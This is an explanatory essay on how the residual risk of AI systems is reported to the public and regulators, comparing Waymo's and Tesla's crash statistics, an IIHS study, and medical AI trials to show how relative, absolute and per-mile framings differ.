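# Communicating the residual risk of AI systems to the public and to regulators

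## What residual risk is and how the same risk can be stated in different ways

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards to a system. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, defines it as "risk remaining after risk treatment", a definition taken from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management. Treatment covers anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as adding sensors to a driverless car, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, or having a doctor check a medical system's output. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A residual risk can therefore be small because the harm almost never happens or because it would do little damage.

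AI developers report the residual risk of their systems in several forms. Driverless car companies publish crash rates, often alongside those of human drivers. Companies that build language models publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, safeguards and known failures. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue for an overall rating such as "low". Passengers, neighbours and officials then decide, partly from these statements, whether to accept the risk. The same risk can always be stated in several accurate ways, and choosing between them is called framing.

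No useful AI system has a residual risk of zero. A driverless car that never leaves the depot hits nobody, and a chatbot that refuses every request gives no dangerous answers, but neither is useful. A system in use meets situations its developers did not foresee and people who behave badly, and its safeguards sometimes fail. A filter strict enough to catch every dangerous question also turns away many innocent ones. NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because unrealistic expectations lead organisations to waste scarce resources. Similarly, the EU's AI Act, in the text of the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, and requires the residual risk to be "judged to be acceptable". The paragraph sets no numerical limit, so someone has to judge whether the risk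 is acceptable, using whatever description of it they have.

### The parts of a risk figure

The public safety page of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how many details a single figure depends on. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car ("rider-only" miles, in Waymo's terms) in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. According to the page, they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, which amounts to 55 fewer crashes.

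A failure rate depends on what is counted as a failure. Waymo counts a crash when its vehicle made contact with something, whoever was at fault. It leaves out cars waiting in a legal parking space, because the police data on human drivers do too. It also doesn't count a car that drives into a closed road and hits nothing.

The reduction also depends on how severe a crash must be to count. The 95% figure covers crashes in which the police recorded a serious injury or a death to anyone involved. If crashes with any reported injury are counted, the reduction falls to 82%, and the implied number of Waymo crashes rises from about 3 to about 180. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) recommends fifteen practices for studies that compare driverless and human crash records. It was written by people from universities, insurers and driverless-car companies, including Waymo, and warns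 that a given percentage reduction in minor crashes does not imply the same reduction in severe ones, because the causes differ. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles to support one.

A statement of risk also needs an exposure, or denominator, which is the number of miles, users, conversations or test scenarios in which the failures could have happened. Without it, a growing fleet can look more dangerous every month, because more driving can bring more crashes even when the crash rate is falling. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), whether a comparison is valid also depends on geography, operating conditions and how the researchers built the benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with a human benchmark, the crash rate of people driving in the same counties. The company adjusts this benchmark towards the neighbourhoods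 its cars use most and excludes freeways from it.

The last part is uncertainty, which matters most when the counts are small. For Atlanta, the page lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes. Waymo drove 8.6 million miles there and had none, while human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance at the benchmark rate of 0.22 per million miles. But a fleet as dangerous as the human benchmark would also have had none about 15% of the time, so the Atlanta result alone is weak evidence about serious crashes. The usual way to show this uncertainty is a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count.

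### One result in several forms

The 95% (94.82% before rounding) is a relative reduction, the percentage by which one rate is lower than another. If the 55 fewer crashes are 94.82% of the crashes that human drivers would have had, then human drivers would have had 55 ÷ 0.9482, or about 58, and Waymo had 58 − 55, or about 3. Every other way of stating the risk can be calculated from these two counts and the 271.3 million miles. The yearly figures below assume someone who travels 12,000 miles a year, roughly what an American motorist drives.

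| Form | Waymo | Human benchmark | Arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes over the whole distance | about 3 | about 58 | as above |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.011 | 0.214 | count ÷ 271.3 |
| Miles between crashes | about 90 million | about 4.7 million | 271.3 million ÷ count |
| Yearly chance at 12,000 miles | about 1 in 7,500 | about 1 in 390 | 12,000 × count ÷ 271.3 million |
| Per 10,000 such travellers a year | about 1 | about 26 | yearly chance × 10,000 |

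The relative reduction is the easiest form to remember, and it answers a real question: does putting this driver in place of a human one make serious crashes rarer? It gives no idea of how many crashes there were. A cut from 58,000 to 3,000 would produce the same percentage. It also depends on the humans as much as on the cars. Waymo reports a 94% reduction in San Francisco and 90% in Phoenix, yet its rate of serious crashes per mile is about twice as high in San Francisco (0.02 per million against 0.01). The San Francisco percentage is better because the human drivers there have about four times the Phoenix rate. (These Waymo rates imply about two crashes in one city and one in the other, so the gap between them could easily be chance.)

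The statement "3 crashes instead of 58" shows how few crashes the comparison rests on, so readers can see that one bad week would change the result. It leaves out the distance driven, so it doesn't help compare fleets of different sizes. The rate per million miles accounts for distance, and officials can use it across cities and companies. But most people will find 0.011 hard to picture, and rounding can distort it. The page prints 0.01 against 0.21, which looks like a 21-fold difference, while the counts give about 19.

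A yearly chance is an absolute risk, the chance of a failure for a stated exposure. It makes sense without a comparison and describes the risk to one person. As a natural frequency, a count out of a group, it is about 1 in 10,000 such travellers a year with Waymo and 26 in 10,000 at the human benchmark. Both risks look small in this form, and the reduction is about a quarter of one percentage point a year, which a reader of "95% fewer" would probably not have guessed. The figures also depend heavily on which severity of crash is counted. For crashes with any reported injury, the yearly chance is about 1 in 120 with Waymo and 1 in 22 at the human benchmark.

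Waymo counts vehicles in crashes where anybody was seriously hurt, so the yearly figure of 1 in 7,500 is a rider's chance of being in a vehicle that has such a crash. The injured person may be a cyclist or someone in the other car, so a rider's own chance of serious injury is presumably lower, but the page has no number for it. The calculation also assumes that a rider's miles are as risky as the fleet's average mile, and the fleet's miles include trips with nobody on board.

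Waymo has also expressed the risk as a time interval. In a June 24 update, Waymo (2026) said its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, which it translated into one fewer serious crash every eight days. That interval shortens as the fleet grows, even if the cars get no safer. By the same arithmetic, the fleet has a serious crash of its own about every five months.

### Why miles between crashes distorts comparisons

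Miles between crashes is the form to avoid when comparing systems, and Waymo advises against it. Its page repeats an example from the RAVE checklist in which system A drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and system B drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Each beats its benchmark by 250,000 miles, so the two improvements look equal. In crashes per million miles, A is at 1 against a benchmark of 1.33, a reduction of 25%, and B is at 2 against a benchmark of 4, a reduction of 50%. Over a million miles, B prevents two crashes, six times as many as A, which prevents a third of a crash.

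The expected number of crashes is the miles driven multiplied by the crashes per mile, so over a fixed distance, equal changes in the crash rate produce equal changes in the number of crashes. Miles between crashes is the reciprocal of that rate, so each additional mile between crashes prevents fewer crashes than the one before. Scanlon and colleagues compare this to fuel economy, where experiments have found that people mistakenly expect equal gains in miles per gallon to save equal amounts of fuel. Going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 5 gallons every 100 miles, while going from 50 to 100 saves 1 gallon.

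Waymo's result shows how large the distortion can get. The increase from 4.7 million to 90 million miles between crashes corresponds to about 55 fewer crashes over the distance driven. Doubling the figure to 180 million would add more miles than that increase did, but it would prevent only one or two more crashes over the same distance.

Miles between crashes is also an unstable measure when crashes are few. Waymo reported 47 fewer serious crashes, a 94% reduction, over 220 million miles to the end of March, which again implies about 3 serious crashes. Between March and June, miles between crashes rose from about 73 million to about 90 million because the fleet drove another 50 million miles without a fourth. A fourth crash would have lowered that figure to 68 million, but the relative reduction would have fallen only from 95% to 93%.

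Scanlon and colleagues also point out that crashes per mile can simply be added. Five incidents per mile of one severity and ten of another make fifteen. Stated as miles per incident, the same rates are 0.2 and 0.1, which combine to 0.067, a result hardly anyone could work out at a glance.

### What riders, bystanders and regulators need to know

Riders can choose whether to take a driverless car, so it helps them to know the chance of harm on a trip or over a year, alongside the same chance for the alternative. On Waymo's figures, the chance of a serious crash on a five-mile trip is about 1 in 18 million, compared with about 1 in 940,000 for the human benchmark.

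A bystander has made no such choice. NIST notes that the people an AI system may harm are not always its users, and for cars they include pedestrians, cyclists and road workers. A chance per 12,000 miles of riding is of little use to a pedestrian, who is not riding in the Waymo. Their risk depends on how many of the cars pass them and how those cars behave. Waymo's 93% reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians is more relevant, but it is also measured per vehicle mile, so it would need to be combined with the volume of traffic on a given street to estimate a pedestrian's risk there.

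Regulators have to decide whether to permit, restrict or recall a system, and a crash rate may not bear on that decision. The California Department of Motor Vehicles regulates the testing and deployment of driverless vehicles in the state, under rules it overhauled in April (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). On November 11 it barred Waymo from every freeway in the state after finding an "imminent hazard" because the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers present (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Three of the cars had driven into a closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no collisions or injuries.

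Both sides could be right, because a count of crashes leaves out near misses and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. The 95% figure could therefore be accurate without showing whether a road crew was safe. The department was also dealing with residual risk in the strict sense, since Waymo had already acted to reduce the risk. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo had paused freeway service in several cities in May to improve its handling of construction zones, and that the department described the latest incursion as coming "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo had also issued a recall, which CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covered. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that its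 cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, which a lower crash rate would not be enough to show.

Federal officials have a similar problem with robotaxis and school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) describes the national road safety regulator's inquiry into whether a 2025 software recall had worked.

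### Informing and persuading

Informing people about a risk means helping them make their own decision, even one the developer would dislike, whereas persuading them means steering them toward a particular decision. Someone can persuade using only true numbers, so accuracy alone does not show that a statement is meant to inform.

Two of Waymo's own texts describe the same data differently. In a post of September 24, 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. Waymo explained in a footnote that this number comes from an estimated 841 fewer injury crashes, on the assumption that each would have injured at least one person. "At least" therefore allows for more than one injured person per crash, but not for uncertainty in the estimate of 841 crashes, which rests partly on an adjustment for human crashes not reported to the police. On its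 safety page, Waymo is more careful, acknowledging that a confidence interval for that adjustment is not straightforward to compute and that no perfect like-for-like comparison between human and driverless data exists.

The post never gives the number of crashes the cars did have, and it contains nothing to support someone inclined to refuse the risk. That person would find support on the safety page, which shows, for instance, that injury crashes fell by 96% in collisions at intersections but by only 48% in front-to-rear collisions. The post is not deceptive, and it links to the full data. A company that believes its cars prevent injuries has good reason to argue for them. The harm comes when a rider or an official reads a text written to persuade as if it were written to inform.

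### Five positions on how to report the risk

There is no agreement on which of these forms a developer owes the public and regulators. Five positions cover most of the dispute:

- Developers should compare the system with the people it replaces, because the realistic alternative to a robotaxi is an ordinary human driver.
- Developers should publish absolute numbers with their exposure and uncertainty, and let readers make the comparisons.
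- Good averages do not excuse careless conduct, so the test should be whether the system took the care that a responsible person would have taken in the same situation.
- Where nobody can measure how often a harm will occur, as with rare and catastrophic misuse of a language model, a reasoned argument ending in a verdict such as "low" is more honest than a number.
- Regulators should receive the underlying records, so that they do not have to depend on a summary the developer wrote.

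Much of the disagreement depends on whether framing changes what the public will accept and whether officials interpret risk figures any better than the public does.

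## The case for comparing AI with the people it replaces

When a city keeps robotaxis off its streets, most of the journeys they would have made still happen with human drivers, who also crash. If robotaxis crash *m* times per million miles and human drivers crash *h* times, each million miles driven by people instead of robotaxis adds *h* − *m* crashes. A regulator who judges the AI by *m* alone will miss those additional crashes.

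Jonathan Adkins is chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the road safety offices of the US states. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (July 2026), he complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human driving that kills more than 36,000 people a year in the US. He wants the standard to be "progress, not perfection", as for seat belts and airbags, and wants officials to go by data from millions of miles rather than a single viral video. Waymo also compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same places, because it wants to measure their effect on the status quo. Researchers have assessed automatic emergency braking in the same way.

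The best-known version of the argument is about timing. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research organisation, modelled the effects of introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers, and of waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo summarises the result as showing that earlier deployment can prevent more harm. As a rough illustration (not RAND's), if cars that are 10% safer than human drivers took over a tenth of US driving, they would save about 360 lives a year, assuming 36,000 annual road deaths. Waiting ten years for a better car would mean 3,600 deaths that the early car would have prevented. The better car would then have to make up for those deaths by saving more lives than the early car would have saved from that point on. It could not do so if engineers would have improved the early car on the same schedule anyway.

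That last condition is the weak point. Early deployment might speed up improvement, because cars on the road meet situations that no test track provides, but it might also stop improvement altogether. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian in 2023. A large fleet only 10% safer than human drivers would still have many crashes for the public to react to, so the argument works better for cars that are much safer than people.

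### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

The argument requires a value for *h*, which is hard to get. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until June 2025, these included any physical contact. Human drivers report far less, and Waymo makes four main adjustments to make the two sets of records comparable.

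The comparison starts with outcomes that are recorded similarly for robotaxis and human drivers: an injury to anyone, an airbag going off, or a serious injury or death. A dented bumper is a poor choice because a robotaxi company reports it and a person often doesn't. For serious crashes, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if an officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death, the same codes used to count serious crashes by human drivers. If the report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown. Waymo has only about 3 serious crashes in the comparison, so even one unknown case could affect the result.

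Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. It gives the example of two people who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet has done as badly as either driver, yet it looks twice as dangerous against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. The human rate was therefore 1.9 per million miles counting crashes and 3.3 counting vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi company's record with the 1.9 from a government summary makes its robotaxis look almost 1.8 times worse than they are.

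The next adjustment is large and favours Waymo. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the human rate in police records has to be multiplied by 100 ÷ 68, or about 1.47. Waymo applies this correction only to its comparison of crashes with any reported injury. The corrected human rate is 3.77 per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo's cars. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower rather than 82% lower. About 330 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided depend on the correction.

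Some correction is clearly right, since people don't report every crash. But 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ from place to place. Waymo does not correct the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries. If people under-report those as well, Waymo is understating its advantage on those measures.

Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose people crash 4 times per million miles downtown and once per million miles in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.75 crashes per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is 3.25, the rate at which the same people would crash on the fleet's mix of streets. Waymo can't adjust for everything that affects risk, such as time of day. Crash rates are generally higher late at night,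 but the human mileage figures are annual averages.

### An outside check from the insurers' institute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, in July 2026. Waymo scales up the crash numbers for human drivers to include crashes that nobody reported. Teoh and colleagues instead limited the robotaxi numbers to crashes that a person would have reported.

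The three researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because the incident happened off the public road, a person was driving, or it wasn't really a crash (a parking gate coming down on a car, for example). That left 736 crashes with a usable description. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car hadn't carried expensive sensors and a well-known company's name. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and kept both groups, which together made up 22% of the 736.

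Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymos with no human driver. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had a rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

The human drivers covered about 4,400 times as many miles as Waymo, but this imbalance hardly matters. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, which is about an eighth of Waymo's 64 crashes and a tenth of 1% of the 900,000 human crashes. Nearly all the uncertainty in the comparison therefore comes from Waymo's count, and more human data would hardly reduce it.

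IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means almost nothing because it compares only two Waymo crashes, in about half a million miles, with the 1.9 expected of human drivers.

The result depends heavily on how three people interpreted short crash accounts that the companies wrote and often partly redacted. If they had counted all 372 of Waymo's driverless crashes, its rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, but that would compare crashes as minor as a scraped bumper with crashes reported to the police. Waymo would have matched the human rate with about 203 crashes. For that to be the true count, the reviewers must have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 crashes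 they left out, or nearly half.

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against whether each report mentioned the police. Reports mentioned some police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had marked yes, 42% of the maybes and 16% of those they had rejected. They take this to mean their method was conservative. That seems a bit generous, because the same percentages imply about 180 crashes with some police involvement, more than the 159 they counted. But even if Waymo's rate rose in proportion, it would still be about 64% lower than the human rate.

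The study isn't completely independent of Waymo, because it uses Waymo's own mileage figures and two of its authors helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo researchers. Still, if there were no real difference, Waymo would have had to report about three times the miles it drove to produce a gap this size. The result also can't be extended to other companies. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes in the same data, but nobody can calculate a comparable rate without its mileage.

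The biggest gap is that the argument is about saving lives, and the study can't show that Waymo saves any. Waymo had no deaths in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance at the rate in the study. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo has tried to fill this gap by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results are encouraging, but they come from a company's simulation of its own product.

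### Why the two sets of figures differ

IIHS's 68% and Waymo's 95% are compatible. The IIHS figure covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police, while Waymo's covers only those causing serious injury or death and extends eighteen months later, to June 2026. For crashes with any injury, the two figures are nearly the same, at 81% and 82%.

Despite this close agreement, Waymo reports injury rates more than twice as high as Teoh and colleagues at IIHS do, for both human drivers and robotaxis. The human rates differ partly because of Waymo's 32% correction. For robotaxis, Waymo counts any reported injury, while Teoh and colleagues usually left out cases in which someone complained of pain but left the scene. The table applies the 32% correction to the IIHS human rates too, so the remaining difference in human rates comes mainly from which human driving each group chose for comparison.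 All figures are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | IIHS human rate | IIHS rate with 32% correction | Waymo's human benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The IIHS and Waymo benchmarks are almost identical in Phoenix and Los Angeles. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times higher, most likely because of geography. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use most, which are probably denser and more dangerous. Waymo's approach is probably fairer for this purpose, but its 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on the weighting. Waymo publishes the underlying counts for each small square of the map, so anyone can redo the calculation.

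Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that IIHS's low figure of 35% for San Francisco may also reflect inconsistent police reporting. This is likely because 53% of the human crashes on record in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so police in the San Francisco area seem to record fewer minor crashes. (California's threshold for reporting damage is $1,000 and Arizona's is $300.) For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 76% below the human rate in the IIHS data, although that figure is based on five crashes.

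The two also differ on cyclists. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate slightly above the human one, but with a confidence interval from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. With five times the mileage, Waymo reports 9 cyclist injury crashes where human drivers would have had 65. The later data are much stronger evidence, since three crashes can show very little.

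Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on two studies that compare claims by third parties, which come closer than crash counts to measuring who was responsible. As Waymo describes them, the first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. The second covered about 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The researchers also compared Waymo with only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021 and still found reductions of 86% and 90%, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage, at least in insurance claims.

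### Drunk drivers, freeways and empty cars

Critics often complain, as Streetsblog USA did in a headline, that average human driving is too easy to beat. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their human crash rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that these drivers are part of the status quo, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

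As a rough limit on the effect, suppose that half of all human crashes involved drivers who were drunk, distracted or reckless, and that removing those drivers removed none of the miles. (This favors the remaining drivers, because fewer miles would mean a higher rate.) The human rate in the IIHS study would fall to 2.03, and Waymo's would still be 37% lower. On Waymo's own injury figures, the reduction would be 64%. Bad drivers therefore probably don't explain the result, but a sober, careful person who takes a Waymo instead of driving gains less than the headline figure suggests. Waymo uses a stricter standard in its internal tests, an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the hazard, but it has no real-world crash rate for such a driver.

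Both comparisons leave out freeways, for humans as well as for Waymo. This does not bias the result, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the period that IIHS studied, so there was no Waymo freeway driving to compare with human driving. But 22% of the recorded human crashes happened on freeways, so the comparison leaves out a sizeable part of driving. Waymo says it plans to report freeway results separately when it has enough miles. Snow is also missing, because none of Waymo's five areas gets much of it.

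Another objection is that robotaxis drive many miles empty, with no occupants to injure. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymos were empty. Only 6 of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had involved injuries at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, and the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% rather than 81%. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone, including cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags fire even when the car is empty. Crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down 82%, a drop that is hard to attribute to the lack of occupants.

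A robotaxi may drive more miles than it replaces because it also drives empty. For example, replacing a five-mile drive may take eight miles, including the trip to collect the passenger. Teoh and colleagues warn that this extra traffic could reduce or reverse the safety benefit. Waymo answers that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall, but that threshold doesn't follow from its figures. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a Waymo would have to drive 1 ÷ 0.18, or about 5.6 miles, for each human mile it replaces before injury crashes rose. For all police-reportable crashes, the threshold is about 3 miles, using IIHS's figure of 68% fewer crashes per mile.

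Comparing a robotaxi with a human driver makes sense when the passenger would otherwise have driven or taken a taxi. It doesn't make sense when the passenger would otherwise have taken a train, because the robotaxi then replaces no car miles and each mile it drives adds some risk to the road.

None of these objections overturns the main finding. On city streets in these areas, an average mile driven by a Waymo leads to far fewer injuries than one driven by a person. This doesn't show that the next software version will do as well, because Waymo pools all its versions to get enough crashes to analyse. The fleet now has two or three injury crashes a week, so a release that doubled that rate would show up fairly soon. A release that doubled the rate of serious crashes would add only about one every five months, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Waymo decides whether its cars are safe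 enough before each release, using a structured argument backed by evidence, called a safety case, and doesn't treat the comparison with human drivers as proof.

### Tesla's comparison

Tesla's safety figures show how badly a comparison with humans can mislead when the two sides aren't comparable. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system (FSD) drives while a person watches and takes over when necessary, so it doesn't replace the driver. According to company figures from November 2025, reported in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), Teslas in North America had 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles with FSD on, or one every 5.1 million miles. Tesla compared this with a US average of one every 698,781 miles and claimed seven times fewer major collisions. Elon Musk and other Tesla leaders have also cited figures that put FSD at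 up to ten times safer than human drivers, according to *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in Claims Journal.

Tesla says on its website that it calculates the US average by dividing all the miles driven in the country by the estimated number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger car needed a tow. But Tesla's own major collisions are mostly those that set off an airbag or a similar single-use device. Many cars need a tow after a crash that didn't set off the airbags, so the US average includes milder crashes. Tesla argues that the tow-away data match its own more closely than the other federal sources it considered. In a June letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two Democratic senators reply that Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag deployments.

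Tesla based some of the other US averages partly on data from its own cars. For minor collisions, it took the ratio of minor to major collisions among its manually driven cars and applied it to the national figure. It used a similar method to split the national figure between highways and other roads. Comparing FSD with the US average for minor collisions therefore means comparing it partly with other Teslas.

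The cars differ as well. The average car on US roads is more than 12 years old and lacks many of the safety features of a new Tesla. "Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters, whose investigation Carrier Management (2026) republished. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* compares miles between major collisions on highways. Teslas with FSD on went 8.9 million miles, 5.9 times the US average of 1.5 million. But Teslas with modern safety features and a person driving went about 5 million, so most of the apparent advantage had nothing to do with FSD. Compared with those cars, Teslas with FSD on went only 1.8 times as far, and the reduction in crashes per mile drops from 83% to 44%.

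Tesla agrees that the comparison within its own fleet is more direct, but drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a body of evidence for European regulators, reports that 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in Teslas with modern safety features. Tesla's US averages imply that major collisions are about three times as common per mile on other roads as on highways. This difference in road types alone would make FSD look about 16% safer even if it had no effect on safety.

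Tesla deals with this by comparing highways with highways and local streets with local streets. It still finds 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD than with manual driving in Teslas that have modern safety features. But the same problem exists within each type of road. If people take over in blinding sun or heavy rain, those dangerous miles count as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it describes the results as associations, not causal estimates.

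Koopman raises two more problems with how crashes are counted. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. A very violent crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman concludes that the November report shows nothing useful about FSD's safety, and that a fair test might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. This seems right for the comparison with the US average. The later fleet figures are harder to dismiss, because the gaps are large and fairly consistent, but they don't separate the effect of FSD from the effect of where and when people choose to use it.

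At most, the figures support a claim about owners who supervise FSD and choose when to use it. They can't show how the software would perform alone, and Tesla itself partly credits the supervising driver for its low collision rates. The distinction matters for oversight because Tesla also presented these figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, as Stan (2026) reported in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*.

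### Two comparisons from medicine

Tesla has no randomized trial of its drivers, but medical researchers can solve the problem of who uses the AI, and when, by assigning it at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. The women were randomly assigned to have their scans read either by radiologists with help from AI or by two radiologists without it. Groups this large should be alike in age, health and everything else that affects the women's risk, so a difference in results beyond chance is very likely due to the AI.

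The radiologists who used AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those who didn't, and raised no more false alarms. The rest came to light between screenings. The share of cancers missed at screening therefore fell by about a quarter, from 26.2% to 19.5%, but the number missed fell by only 12%, which could be chance. The share fell further than the number because the AI group found more cancers at screening (about 29% more, if the groups were equal in size), which raised the total. Finding more cancers early is probably good for most of these women, but some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but whoever reports the trial still has to choose which result to put first.

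The trial is good evidence for using this kind of AI alongside radiologists in a screening programme like Sweden's. An interim analysis also found that the AI cut their reading work by 44%. The trial provides no evidence about AI reading scans without a radiologist.

In October 2026, Microsoft reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* how its MAI-DxO system compared with generalist doctors on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, and doctors with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. In the form that Waymo uses, the system made 73% fewer wrong diagnoses than the doctors on the hard cases and 62% fewer on the emergency cases.

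Those numbers resemble the ones on Waymo's safety page, but they come from a simulation with no real patients, while Waymo's come from streets where mistakes injure people. The simulation also counts every wrong diagnosis the same, whether it would have led to a week of discomfort or a death. The human benchmark is debatable too, at least for the hardest cases, where a generalist in a hospital would normally call in a specialist. The results are a strong reason to test the system in a trial with patients, but until that trial is done, a regulator can't know how often the system would harm them.

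## The case for absolute numbers with their exposure and uncertainty

A relative reduction, such as 73% fewer wrong diagnoses, doesn't show how common the failures are. Many risk communication researchers therefore prefer to state how many failures to expect in a given number of uses, and how uncertain that estimate is. Three of the best-known are Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist; David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician; and Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University.

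Gigerenzer often cites a 1995 warning from the UK's medicines safety committee that a new generation of contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gigerenzer and colleagues link the scare to an estimated 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the following year. The warning was accurate, but women couldn't tell from it that the risk was still small.

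Relative figures can also make a benefit sound large. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast screening, which sounds very effective if it "reduces the risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%". In absolute terms, one fewer woman in 1,000 dies of the disease. Together, the two figures imply a fall from 4 deaths per 1,000 women to 3.

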